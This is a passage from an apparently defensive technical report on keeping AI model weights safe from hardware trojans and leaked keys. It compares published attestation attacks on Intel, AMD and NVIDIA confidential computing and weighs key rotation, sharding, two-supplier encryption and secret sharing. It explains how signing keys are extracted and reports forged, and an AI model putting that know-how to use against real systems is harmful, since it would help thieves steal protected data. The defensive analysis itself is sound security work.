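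After Becker and colleagues published their work, the computer scientist Perry Metzger argued on a cryptography mailing list that chip companies should give customers access to the generator's raw output, because customers shouldn't have to trust every person in a long supply chain (Metzger, 2013, *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*). An owner could then process the raw noise in separate software and avoid a trojan in the chip's own processing stage. Caliptra's health tests examine the noise from each physical source, so they wouldn't detect a trojan in the later processing. But its generator has an optional setting that lets firmware read the internal state, which a tester could use to check that stage. The setting would have to be off in normal use, because a hacker who can read the state may be able to predict future keys.

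Owners can protect themselves more simply by combining random values from chips made by different companies. If two such values, R₁ and R₂, are independent, then R₁ ⊕ R₂ is unpredictable as long as either one is. An attacker would have to compromise both generators, or the device that combines their outputs.

### Key bits hidden in ciphertext

Encryption itself can provide a covert channel. Mihir Bellare, Kenneth Paterson and Phillip Rogaway analysed what they call algorithm-substitution attacks in *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (2014). The attacker replaces an encryption program or circuit with one that produces valid ciphertext but secretly leaks the key. The recipient can still decrypt every message and has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

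The attack exploits the random choices that many encryption schemes make. Suppose the encryptor picks a random nonce for each message. A subverted encryptor can instead put an encrypted piece of the key there, which looks just as random. With 12-byte nonces, three messages would be enough for a 256-bit key. A slower version works even when the scheme doesn't send the random value openly. The subverted encryptor tries random values until the ciphertext C satisfies

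F_S(C) = b

where b is the next key bit and F_S is a function with a one-bit output that only someone with the attacker's secret S can calculate. This takes two tries on average and leaks one bit per message, so 256 messages carry the whole key.

The channel could carry any secret the circuit can access. For example, an accelerator's encrypted outputs could contain the data key for the weights. An outbound bandwidth cap wouldn't stop the leak, because the hidden bits don't make the messages longer.

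Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway's remedy is to require that the recipient accept only one ciphertext for each key, message and position in the sequence, which leaves the encryptor no free choices. AES-GCM meets this requirement if the nonce is a simple counter and the recipient rejects any other value, because the same key, nonce and plaintext always give the same ciphertext and tag. A subverted encryptor then has to produce exactly what an honest one would, or the recipient will notice. Bellare et al. proved that under these conditions the ciphertext cannot leak any information about the key.

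This takes few resources and is worth doing wherever an accelerator encrypts data. But the proof holds only if the trojan never corrupts a message. The OpenTitan trojan described earlier replaces a block of ciphertext with the encrypted key, and by the time the recipient notices the damage, the key may already have leaked. The system would need to check messages before they leave the building and treat a failed decryption as a possible theft instead of an ordinary transmission error. The proof also doesn't cover leaks through power, timing or message order.

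Some operations require random choices. A Diffie–Hellman exchange is secure only if each side picks an unpredictable number, so a trojan has some room to hide bits in every new session. Signatures are easier to control. Caliptra's elliptic-curve signatures involve no random choice, so signing the same message twice with the same key should give the same result, which a tester can check.

### What detection can promise

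Ordinary functional tests can miss a trojan with a rare trigger, because no manufacturer can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible keys and messages. Lin and colleagues' trojans have no trigger, but they also pass these tests because they never change the output.

Lin and colleagues describe a better test for their spread-signal trojan. The tester averages many power measurements with one key, flips a single bit of the key, and repeats the measurements. Any systematic difference that the cipher doesn't explain may come from a trojan. On an accelerator, the tester could run only the cipher engine, which would remove most of the noise that hides the trojan in normal use. This looks practical for a well-equipped laboratory, although they had not yet tested how detectable their trojans were. The test would still miss a trojan that stays inactive until the chip is in a data centre.

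Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a design, can cover every input. It is too demanding for a whole accelerator but much more realistic for a small key-handling block. Let y(K, x) be everything that leaves the block apart from the result of the cipher, including the timing, where K is the key and x stands for all other inputs. The designer would try to prove that

y(K, x) = y(K′, x) for all K, K′ and x

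which means that nothing except the cipher's result depends on the key. A second proof would show that this result is always the one that the cipher's definition requires. Together, these would rule out a trojan in the block's logic that sends the key to another part of the chip or puts it in the ciphertext. A trojan that leaks through power could satisfy both, so the designer should also look for circuitry that receives the key without contributing to the result.

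An open design makes this kind of checking easier because outsiders can repeat it. The security company NCC Group (2023) assessed Caliptra's hardware and firmware for Microsoft before the first full release. But reviews and proofs of a design can't detect changes a foundry makes afterwards, such as altering the electrical properties of existing gates.

An inspector can check a finished chip against its design by removing the chip's layers one at a time, photographing them with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. Becker and colleagues argued that their trojan would be extremely hard to find this way because it leaves the wiring and the shapes of the transistors unchanged. Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can reveal such dopant changes, though the inspector needs many more images.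 Endres Puschner and colleagues tested imaging on a larger scale in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) and found 37 of 40 deliberate changes across four chips. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. Current accelerators have much finer features, so inspectors would probably miss more changes on them.

Size is again in the defender's favour if the inspector can concentrate on the key-handling circuits. The H100's die covers about 814 square millimetres, more than 3,000 times the area of a block like Caliptra. The inspector would also have to follow every wire that enters or leaves the block, and check any other engine that receives the key. (Dividing the key-handling circuits among several suppliers is another way to limit what one malicious manufacturer can reach.)

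Imaging destroys the chip, so it works best against a trojan that the foundry put in every copy. If only 1 per cent of the chips had the trojan, an owner would have to destroy about 300 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Most buyers couldn't do the inspection themselves, because it requires the chip's layout, which the chip company normally keeps secret. They would have to negotiate access or pay for an independent inspection. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to approach accelerator vendors while a chip is still being designed, since security features take years to develop and customers can't influence the design afterwards.

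## Leaked attestation keys and wrongly released weight keys

A trojan could help a thief get the data key indirectly by leaking an attestation key, the private key a chip uses to sign reports about itself. The attestation key doesn't decrypt anything, but a key release service gives the data key to any machine whose report passes its checks. A thief with a real chip's attestation key can use any computer to sign a report that passes, and the service might then encrypt the data key for the thief and send it.

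### How the two leaks compare

An attestation key is usually 256 or 384 bits long, so, much like a data key, it would leak through a channel of 1 kilobit per second in well under a second. The two kinds of key differ more in what the thief has to do afterwards.

| | Leaked data key | Leaked attestation key |
|---|---|---|
| Typical length | 256 bits | 256 or 384 bits |
| What it opens | Every stored copy encrypted under it | Nothing directly, but it may obtain any data key that the service would release to that chip |
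| Lifetime | Until the developer replaces it | Until the chip's firmware changes, or longer if the thief has the chip's permanent identity key |
| How to replace it | Re-encrypt the weights | Update the firmware, or replace the chip |
| What else the thief needs | The matching ciphertext | The matching ciphertext, a connection to the key release service, and a report that satisfies its policy |
| Chance of detection during use | Almost none, since the thief can decrypt the file offline | Better, since the service can check and record each request |

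A leaked attestation key is more dangerous than a leaked data key in one respect. If the developer re-encrypts the weights with a new data key, the leaked data key won't decrypt the new copies, but a thief with an attestation key can ask the service for the new data key.

Leaking an attestation key is most useful when the trojan is in a chip that never handles the data key, such as the GPU in NVIDIA's usual arrangement. If an accelerator receives the data key, as in Ascend-CC, a trojan in it can leak that key directly, so leaking an attestation key adds little.

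### How a GPU proves its identity

Gu and colleagues traced how an H100 proves that it is genuine. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique Device Identity Key into the GPU's fuses, and only the GPU's Secure Processor can access it. When the GPU starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key:

attestation key = F(fused secret, firmware measurements)

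If the firmware changes, the attestation key changes too. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and NVIDIA signs a certificate for the identity key. Three more certificates, for the provisioner, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority, complete a chain of five.

A key release decision then goes roughly as follows:

1. The verifier gets the two lowest certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, so a hacked driver can't supply a false one.
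2. It checks every signature in the chain and asks NVIDIA's online service whether anyone has revoked a certificate.
3. It requests a report that includes a fresh random number, and checks the report's signature against the attestation certificate.
4. It compares the measurements in the report with the expected values in files that NVIDIA signs and publishes.
5. The key release service considers the result together with the CPU's evidence, and releases the data key if both satisfy the developer's policy.

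A forged report would pass the third step because the thief has the key that produces a valid signature. The other checks are little help, because the thief can get the certificates from the GPU, which gives them to anyone who asks, and copy the expected measurements from NVIDIA's files.

A leaked identity key would be worse than a leaked attestation key, because the thief could generate a new attestation key for any firmware version and sign a certificate for it. A firmware update stops a thief who has only the derived attestation key, provided the service rejects the old firmware, but it does not replace the identity key in the fuses.

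A GPU's attestation key isn't enough to get the data key under NVIDIA's arrangement, because the data key goes to the confidential VM on the CPU. The thief would also need acceptable evidence from a CPU. Intel says in its documentation that a GPU on its own is not a complete trusted environment.

A thief could get this evidence by running the developer's approved software in a real confidential VM, on a server the thief owns, and connecting the VM to a fake GPU. If the service accepted the server, the VM would decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the fake GPU, which would hold the session keys. The thief would get the plaintext weights without seeing the data key. This possibility follows from the design, but none of the published attacks below demonstrates it.

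A CPU's attestation key is more directly useful because a thief who has it can pose as the VM and receive the data key. CPUs are also where researchers have recovered such keys.

### Attestation keys recovered from CPUs

Intel has two main confidential-computing systems. SGX protects part of a program in an area called an enclave, and TDX protects a whole VM. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. Attestation reports from SGX and TDX both rely on a provisioning key in each processor, which certifies the key that signs the reports.

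*SGX.fail*, a 2022 paper by Stephan van Schaik and colleagues, surveyed attacks on SGX and examined how well Intel's updates protected two commercial products. One was the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private. The researchers used software to exploit a processor flaw and extract the network's master key, which decrypts those transactions.

Three attacks in 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, targeted SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000 and the researchers had a signing key in under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. They used the key to forge reports that Intel's verification software accepted. They then used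 a forged report to join the Secret Network's test network, which sent them its master secret.

This closely resembles the attack on model weights. The researchers stole a short signing key, used it to impersonate trusted hardware, and received a different key that protected other people's data.

WireTap works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically. If P is a block of data and T is a value that depends on its memory address, the ciphertext is

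C = E_K(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

The same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext as long as the encryption key K doesn't change, so someone watching the memory can recognise a value without decrypting it. When a processor signs a report, it chooses a secret number k and looks up precomputed values according to the bits of k. Someone who recognises which values it looked up can work out k.

A single k is enough to get the signing key. In ECDSA, the signature method involved, a signature consists of two public numbers, r and s. If z is the number that represents the signed message and n is a public constant, the private key is

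d = (s × k − z) / r mod n

A trojan could therefore leak k from one signature instead of the signing key. Well-protected key storage wouldn't prevent this, because k appears only in the signing circuit.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is a cheaper attack, using an interposer that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The interposer makes two memory addresses refer to the same physical location, so the processor grants access to memory it should protect. In their conference abstract, reposted by cysecstream (2026), the researchers say they extracted the provisioning key from an SGX server and bypassed attestation on up-to-date SEV-SNP machines. KU Leuven warns that maintenance staff or a government could use the attack without leaving a trace.

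In *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), first disclosed in October 2025, the WireTap team extended its work to the newer DDR5 memory. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, but the attacker also has to compromise the operating system kernel, as Bruce Schneier (2025) notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key of an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status from a single signing operation. They used it to approve their own attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they recovered signing keys from software running inside a confidential VM.

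TEE.fail also defeated NVIDIA's attestation. Chuang and colleagues combined a forged TDX report with a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and presented both as their own. They passed NVIDIA's checks while running workloads, including the front end of a language model, with no hardware protection. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or forge its signature.

| Attack | Target | Access | Equipment cost | What it recovered | Reported effect on NVIDIA attestation |
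|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX.fail | Intel SGX | Software | No special equipment | Secret Network's master key | None |
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Physical | Under $1,000 | SGX signing key | None |
| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Physical | Under 50 euros | Intel provisioning key, plus a bypass of AMD attestation | None |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Physical, plus control of the kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel provisioning key, and signing keys from an AMD confidential VM | Passed, using another machine's GPU report |

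These were physical or side-channel attacks on chips that their makers had built as intended. None involved a trojan, so they aren't evidence that someone could put one in an accelerator. They are good evidence that one small key can be valuable, because once the researchers had it, they didn't need to break the memory encryption on anyone else's machine. A trojan might also reach keys that an interposer can't, such as a GPU's identity key, which never travels over the memory wires outside the package.

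### How the vendors responded

Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new work doesn't change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It says the research applies to DDR5 platforms with fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations, and AMD took the same position on Battering RAM. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that microcode updates can't change the memory encryption in existing processors.

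Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat that secure enclaves should protect against. Intel and AMD did publish these exclusions in advance. The exclusions are reasonable for a company that keeps its servers in its own guarded building, but much harder to accept for a developer that ships encrypted weights to a customer's premises, where the customer can open the server.

A 2026 attack on AMD needed no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted a 256-bit secret from the fuses of EPYC Milan, the first processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives its attestation keys from this secret, R, with a chain of hashes. In simplified form, firmware with security version v receives

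S_v = H^(255−v)(R)

where H is a one-way function and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. Someone who breaks into old firmware can calculate the secrets for even older versions, but not for newer ones. Someone who has R can calculate them all and forge reports for any version, including fixed versions that AMD hasn't written yet.

The chip prevented firmware from reading R, but not from altering the fuses that held it. Shen and Qin used old, vulnerable firmware to write to one bit at a time, then worked out the bit's original value from whether the resulting attestation key changed.

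AMD replied that its expert saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. This answer isn't very convincing, because the hash chain exists to keep a flaw in old firmware from endangering reports from new firmware. A developer whose service still releases keys to Milan servers would probably do better to stop.

### Which defences survive a malicious chip

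In the interposer attacks, researchers took keys from machines they could open, but a trojan could leak a key from a machine inside the owner's building. Some of the best defences against machines controlled by outsiders are much weaker against such a leak.

Revocation works against any stolen attestation key, but only after somebody knows about the theft. Until then the certificate looks valid, and theft by a trojan gives the owner no obvious reason to check. Revocation also can't recall a data key that the service has already released. If a foundry put the trojan in every chip of a design, the owner might have to revoke its entire fleet, which would be extremely expensive to do on suspicion.

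NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes a check that the random number in an attestation report matches the one the verifier sent. This stops replays of old reports, but a thief with the signing key can immediately sign a new report containing the right number.

An allow-list accepts only named machines. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a version in which an organisation signs a certificate for the permanent ID of each CPU it operates. The verifier performs normal attestation and then checks that the ID in the evidence matches the organisation's certificate. In the prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel systems. An organisation can also revoke a machine without waiting for the chip vendor.

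This is a strong defence against someone who buys a server and extracts its key, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to that server's ID, which isn't on the list. But if a trojan leaks the key of a listed chip, the forged report has a listed ID and passes. Sakurai puts supply-chain compromise out of scope and makes each organisation responsible for its own purchasing.

Resetting a chip's identity on delivery protects against earlier copies of the keys, but not against a trojan still in the chip. Caliptra's owner-programmed fuses have the same limit. Sakurai mentions Intel's SGX Factory Reset as a way to do such a reset. The reset is useful even without a trojan, because chip vendors know the attestation keys or the secrets behind them, and a thief might steal them from the vendor's records.

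Proof of location adds evidence about where a machine is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) links a TDX report to a statement signed by a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. The verifier compares the two sources' measurements of the same software. In the version with a physical TPM, a thief who has only the CPU's key can't sign the TPM's statement.

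This defence has the best chance of working against a malicious CPU, since the TPM can be a different chip from a different supplier. But a thief with the CPU's key can forge measurements that match the TPM's. If the thief has also hacked the host and can get fresh statements from the real TPM, the forged measurements and real statements may pass together. Rezabek and colleagues also trust the data centre's operator to protect the hardware, so an infected chip inside a well-run data centre is largely outside their threat model.

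Cloud providers have been slow to vouch for their machines. The Ritual engineer found that Google Cloud gave no signed statement that a TDX or SEV-SNP machine was in its data centres, though it was reportedly working on one. Microsoft's Azure did provide such a statement. Intel has since released Platform Ownership Endorsements, which let any owner of Intel machines sign a statement that the machines are its own, though Sakurai notes that they cover only SGX and TDX.

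TEE.fail used a borrowed GPU report, so proving that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine may be a further defence. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a verifier that checks a TDX report together with a GPU report, but two valid reports can come from different machines. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a draft standard for Azure, would require cryptographic proof that the CPU and GPU are linked before a service releases any keys.

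If neither chip is compromised, this stops a host from substituting another machine's GPU. But a thief who has the CPU's key can fake the CPU's side of the proof, and may then need only to rent a real GPU. Listing the exact CPU and GPU in each server would strengthen the defence, because a leaked GPU key would then work only alongside evidence from one particular CPU. An outsider can't produce that evidence without that CPU's key or control of the server.

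| Defence | Key extracted from an outsider's machine | Key leaked by a trojan in the owner's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation | Works after discovery | Works after discovery, but may disable every chip of that design |
| Fresh challenge | Fails | Fails |
| Allow-list | Works | Fails |
| Proof of location | Works if the thief can't get a trusted machine's TPM to sign | May work if the TPM is honest and the thief can't use it |
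| Linking CPU and GPU evidence | Fails if the thief has the CPU's key and a real GPU | Helps if the other chip is honest and the owner lists the pairs |

Keeping the thief away from the key release service is more reliable against a trojan than any of these defences. An attestation key is useful only to someone who can send the service a request, whereas a data key works on any computer. If the service is on an isolated network inside the facility, as it could be under Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 design, a thief outside can't present a forged report. An owner that loads models only occasionally could also require two people to approve each release, and investigate any request that didn't match a planned start-up.

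This is much harder for a developer whose models run on customers' premises or in several clouds, because its service has to accept requests from outside. The developer can still restrict each chip to one network location and one model, and raise an alarm if the same chip ID appears in two places. A thief would then need to get into the customer's network and make a request that looked like a normal restart.

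## Rotating, narrowing and splitting keys

An owner who can't rule out a trojan can still make a leaked key less useful by replacing keys often, using each key for less data, or splitting the secret between chips so that no single chip ever has everything needed to read the weights. Splitting the secret is the most effective of these against a trojan, and replacing keys is the least.

### Replacing keys

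When a company rotates its keys, it may replace only the wrapping key, leaving the data key and the encrypted weights unchanged. This doesn't help if a trojan has leaked the data key. It helps only if the wrapping key is in danger, and even then it doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the old wrapped keys.

To replace the data key, the owner has to decrypt the weights and encrypt them again under a new one. Ascend-CC decrypts at 6.1 gigabytes per second, and at that speed one pass through a 1.5-terabyte model takes about four minutes. Finding and destroying every copy encrypted under the old key, including backups, is much harder. The new key should be freshly random, because if the owner calculated each key from the one before, a thief with one key could work out all the later ones.

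How often the owner has to do this depends on the speed of the leak. Suppose a trojan leaks r bits per second after error correction, the key is in use for T seconds, the key is k bits long, and the attacker can search for b missing bits. The key stays safe only if

r × T < k − b

Suppose the owner replaces a 256-bit key every day. Ordinary computers are far too slow to search for 80 missing bits, but a careful owner might assume that a state with a great deal of specialised hardware could do it. To keep more than 80 bits missing until the key is replaced, the leak has to be slower than (256 − 80) / 86,400, or about 0.002 bits per second.

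| Key lifetime | Fastest leak the owner can tolerate |
|---|---|
| One hour | One bit every 20 seconds |
| One day | One bit every 8 minutes |
| 30 days | One bit every 4 hours |
| One year | One bit every 50 hours |

These limits apply to the combined leak rate of all infected chips. If 64 accelerators held the same daily key and each leaked a different part of it, each would have to leak more slowly than about one bit every nine hours to stay within them.

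Almost every channel that researchers have measured is far too fast for rotation to help. Against the slowest in MIRI's survey, at 5 bits per second, the owner would have to replace the key every 35 seconds, which is less time than re-encryption takes. Rotation is more promising against a device like the monitor in Cankaya's verification system, which could reveal perhaps one bit a day through deliberate faults. The device would need 176 days to leak enough of a key, so replacing the data key every few months would prevent this.

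But the inequality holds only if the leak stops when the owner retires the key. A trojan that keeps a 32-byte copy can finish leaking it later. T is then the time until the chip leaves service, and over five years the owner could tolerate a leak of only one bit every ten days. Cutting the power to every chip at each key change would erase copies in ordinary memory, though not in permanent storage. This precaution takes little effort and seems worth taking.

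Rotating keys can't protect ciphertext that a thief has already taken, but it can make the leaked key less likely to match the stolen copy. If a trojan leaks one bit an hour and the owner changes the key daily, the trojan can leak enough to recover only about one key in seven. A thief with a copy from one random day would have about a 14 per cent chance of getting the right key. That chance rises if the thief can return for more copies or finds old backups that the owner forgot to destroy.

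### Giving each key less to decrypt

An owner can also divide the weights into pieces, or shards, and encrypt each under its own key, but the keys are still small in total. Ten thousand 256-bit keys come to 2.56 million bits, or 320 kilobytes, which is about three million times smaller than a terabyte of weights. Leaking all of them would take 43 minutes over a channel of 1 kilobit per second, or six days at 5 bits per second.

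The benefit of splitting keys depends on which chips hold them. If 64 accelerators share a model and all have the same data key, one infected chip can leak the key to the whole file. If each has only the keys to its own share, an infected chip exposes about 1.6 per cent of the weights. RAND says it isn't clear that a fraction as small as 1 per cent is useful to a thief, but warns that this could change.

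This is a good defence against an attacker who can tamper with only a few chips. It is weaker against a foundry that puts a trojan in every copy, because the thief then needs 64 leaks, which is inconvenient but may be feasible.

Running many copies of the model weakens the separation too. If 1 per cent of accelerators, scattered at random, had a trojan and 100 copies were running, the infected chips would hold keys to about 41 of the 64 shares on average. With 1,000 copies, they would almost certainly hold keys to all 64. The thief could combine shares from different copies because every copy has the same weights. If every chip had its own key, the thief would also have to copy the ciphertext prepared for each infected chip.

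Owners should also avoid moving chips between shares. If the software that assigns work gave an infected accelerator a random share every day, that chip would be assigned all 64 in about ten months on average. Large data centres replace and restart machines constantly, so chips could change shares without anyone planning it. Keeping each chip on one share makes repairs less convenient, but without this restriction the extra keys may protect very little.

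A trusted device could further limit a leaked key's usefulness by re-encrypting the weights under a new key each time the model starts and deleting that ciphertext once the accelerators have loaded it. The key would then be useful only to someone who had copied the ciphertext during the few minutes it existed.

One leaked wrapping key can undo all of this. If the owner stores 10,000 wrapped data keys beside the shards and wraps them all under the same key, a thief needs only that key's 256 bits to unwrap them all. The same is true if the owner derives every shard key from one master secret, as the H100 does with its session keys. A key release service can also undo the separation if it gives any approved chip whatever key it requests, so its policy has to limit each chip to the keys for its own shards.

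### Two layers from two suppliers

Thiergart and colleagues take their two-supplier rule for links between facilities from the US National Security Agency's "Rule of Two". The same idea also works against a deliberate trojan. An owner could apply it to stored weights too, though the draft doesn't require this.

With the usual method for large files, the doubly encrypted ciphertext is

C_i = P_i ⊕ E_K₁(N₁, i) ⊕ E_K₂(N₂, i)

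where K₁ and K₂ are independent keys and N₁ and N₂ are their nonces. A thief with only K₁ can remove one random-looking stream, but the other still hides the weights. (The keys really do have to be independent. If both layers used the same key and nonce, the two streams would cancel out and leave the plaintext.)

Suppose the accelerator holds K₁ and a decryption device from another company holds K₂. The owner stores the weights only in a file encrypted first with K₁ and then with K₂. When the model loads, the device removes the K₂ layer and passes the result to the accelerator, which removes the K₁ layer. Because the device never has the plaintext weights and the accelerator never has K₂, a thief who copied the stored file would need a key leaked from each of them.

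The weak point is the connection between the device and the accelerators, where the weights have only one layer of encryption. A thief who recorded that traffic would need only K₁. The owner should therefore put the device close to the accelerators and never save the singly encrypted file.

The two keys also have to stay separate before they reach these chips. If one server's CPU generates both, or one key release service hands out both, a trojan there could leak both. Two brand names also don't guarantee two supply chains. Thiergart and colleagues define different suppliers as different companies producing the devices, which allows both companies to use the same foundry. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, giving one key to the CPU and the other to the GPU would still mean relying on NVIDIA for both chips.

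If the suppliers are independent and each has a one-in-ten chance of supplying a chip with a trojan, the chance that both do is one in a hundred. Using both suppliers requires buying an extra device that can decrypt fast enough to load the model. That seems a modest expense for a company worried about state attackers, and far easier than proving that an accelerator has no trojan.

### Sharing a key between chips

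Secret sharing divides a single key instead of adding a second one. In the simplest version, the owner picks a random 256-bit value S₁ and calculates

S₂ = K ⊕ S₁

One chip gets S₁ and another gets S₂. Each share looks random and reveals nothing about K, but together they give the whole key.

A more flexible version lets any t of n chips recover the key. Working modulo a large prime, the owner chooses a random polynomial f of degree t − 1 with f(0) equal to the key, and gives chip i the share f(i). Any t shares determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while t − 1 shares leave every possible key equally likely. With t = 3 and n = 5, the owner can lose two chips and still recover the key, and a thief who obtains two shares learns nothing about it.

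Splitting a key protects it in storage, but not once a chip combines the shares. If an accelerator collects three shares, reconstructs K and uses it to decrypt the weights, a trojan in the accelerator can copy K just as if the owner had never split it.

To avoid this, the chips have to do the calculation without ever reconstructing the key. Mavroudis, Cvrcek and colleagues (2017), in *A Touch of Evil*, built a security module called Myst that does this with 120 commercial security chips. Each chip i picks a random secret x_i and calculates Y_i = x_i × G, where G is a public point on an elliptic curve. This multiplication is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The chips first exchange hashes of their Y_i, so that a malicious chip can't wait to see the others' values before choosing its own. They then reveal the values and add them up to get a public key. The matching private key is

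x = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_k

but no chip ever calculates this sum. To decrypt something, each chip multiplies a point R from the ciphertext by its own share. Adding the results gives

x₁R + x₂R + … + x_kR = xR

which is what the recipient needs to recover the message. A trojan can leak its own x_i by radio, sound or light, all of which Mavroudis and colleagues allow for, but the thief is still missing the shares of the honest chips. One honest chip in the group is enough to keep the private key secret. If each of k independent foundries has a probability p of producing a bad chip, the group is secure with probability

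1 − p^k

If each of three foundries independently has a 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is uncompromised is 99.9 per cent. Mavroudis and colleagues measured a computational overhead below 1 per cent for decryption and signing.

Myst would be a good place for the private key that unwraps data keys, because leaking that key can undo the separation between shards. It doesn't solve the accelerator's problem, because each data key it unwraps still ends up in plaintext in the machine that requested it. Myst's operations are random number generation, key generation, signing and public-key decryption, which suit 32-byte keys but not terabytes of weights. Anyone who takes over an authorised machine can also use Myst for decryption, although they can't extract the private key.

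### Circuits that tolerate trojans

*Private Circuits III* (Dziembowski, Faust and Standaert, 2016) proposed a more general method, which turns any circuit into a larger one that keeps working correctly even if most of its parts contain trojans. Bronchain, Dassy and colleagues then built the core of such a circuit for AES encryption (*Implementing Trojan-Resilient Hardware from (Mostly) Untrusted Components Designed by Colluding Manufacturers*, 2018).

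A small trusted chip, the master, splits each input into random-looking shares. It sends them to three untrusted chips, which compute on the shares and exchange messages only through the master. Any two of the three could reconstruct the secret together, but none can do so alone. The full design runs several such groups in parallel, and the master takes a majority vote on their results.

Before the owner uses the chips, a trusted tester runs each one a random number of times, up to t, and compares its output with the correct answer. The chips then do at most n real calculations, where n is much smaller than t. Because shares look random, a trojan can't recognise a special input from the attacker or tell a test from real use. It also can't count down to the end of testing, because it doesn't know how many tests there will be. With λ groups, Bronchain and colleagues put the probability of a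 wrong final output at no more than

(4n / t)^⌈λ/2⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Adding groups reduces this probability very quickly, provided that t is more than four times n.

Unlike Myst, this design works even if a single malicious manufacturer makes all the untrusted chips. Bronchain and colleagues argue that using one manufacturer is more realistic than finding many independent foundries, and that there is no accepted way to estimate p in Myst's formula. The owner must still trust the master, but it can be very small. With 13 groups, it would need about 337 gates, compared with about 2,400 for one of the most compact AES circuits, so inspecting it thoroughly is a reasonable goal.

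This approach slows encryption. Their board cost $120 and encrypted about 2.3 megabits per second, so a terabyte would take about 40 days. They estimate that faster connections between the chips would raise this to 55 megabits per second, or about 40 hours per terabyte. They also estimate that, after a week of testing, 13 groups costing $640 in total could encrypt 1 gigabit with about a one in 6 × 10²⁶ chance of error.

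The amount of testing has to grow with the amount of data the design handles, and a terabyte is 8,000 times as much data as a gigabit. Even at 55 megabits per second, a week of tests would cover only about four times the data in a terabyte model, which makes the guarantee worthless. The design is much better suited to unwrapping keys. After one day of testing, five groups could handle about 1,000 bits, or three data keys, with an error probability of 2⁻⁹².

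A more serious limitation for leaked keys is that the guarantee covers only digital trojans, which receive instructions and send out information through a chip's normal inputs and outputs. If two of the three chips in a group leaked their shares by radio or through their power consumption, the thief could combine them. Myst is stronger here because it still protects the key when most of its chips leak by radio. *Time-Modulated Hardware Trojans*, by Momin, Bronchain and Standaert, showed that a trojan making even limited use of timing can get around the 2016 guarantee and expose the key. An owner worried about hidden channels shouldn't rely on the 2016 design alone.

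### Sealed devices and trusted suppliers

RAND's most ambitious proposal is a tamper-resistant hardware security module, built for machine learning, in which the full weights could leave an isolated network. The module would hold the weights as well as their keys, and its hardware would limit fine-tuning so that nobody could reconstruct the weights from a long series of requests.

If every copy of the weights were inside such a device, a leaked key would be useless because there would be no ciphertext elsewhere to decrypt. A trojan in the device would have to send out the weights themselves, which is difficult because they are so large. RAND compares the idea to how root certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, protect their most important private keys, and considers it far more robust than its other recommendations.

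The comparison is encouraging but somewhat generous, because a certificate authority's key fits in one small module, whereas a model like Kimi K3 needs 64 or more accelerators that exchange data very quickly. RAND leaves open how the devices would coordinate during training and whether one could copy its weights to another. If copying is possible, the copies will presumably travel as ciphertext under a short key, and a Trojan could again leak the key instead of the weights. An owner would also have to load each device inside an isolated network and do without ordinary backups. RAND's 2026 design for secure data centres seals off a building instead of a device.

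RAND also recommends getting rid of emergency systems for recovering lost keys. Every recovery system is another place where the key exists and another set of chips that might leak it. Without one, an owner who loses the key permanently loses the data. The owner could reduce the risk of losing a model by keeping a second copy, encrypted under a different key, in the same facility.

The strict supplier limits in RAND's highest security level are meant to keep the trojan out. A highly reliable source, such as a national security agency, would have to vet any outside hardware continuously. These limits would be valuable for accelerators but hard to meet, because few companies can design a competitive accelerator and hardly any can manufacture one. Inspection is unlikely to be an adequate substitute, since Bronchain, Faust and colleagues consider most chips in practical use too complex for it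 to be feasible.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend other protections where the market limits an owner's choice of suppliers, including testing a sample of accelerators for memory isolation, attestation and the rejection of unsigned firmware. A chip with a key-leaking trojan could pass all three tests. They also mention the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, which vets chip manufacturers, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors.

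Supplier limits are much more practical for small chips that handle keys, such as security modules, the second decryption device or the master in a trojan-resilient circuit. These chips don't need the newest manufacturing technology, so the owner has more suppliers to choose from. However, a very short list of approved suppliers could conflict with the two-supplier rule. By the earlier arithmetic, two independent suppliers that each have a one-in-ten chance of supplying a trojan are as safe as one with a one-in-a-hundred chance, and they may be easier to find.

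### Which measures to put first

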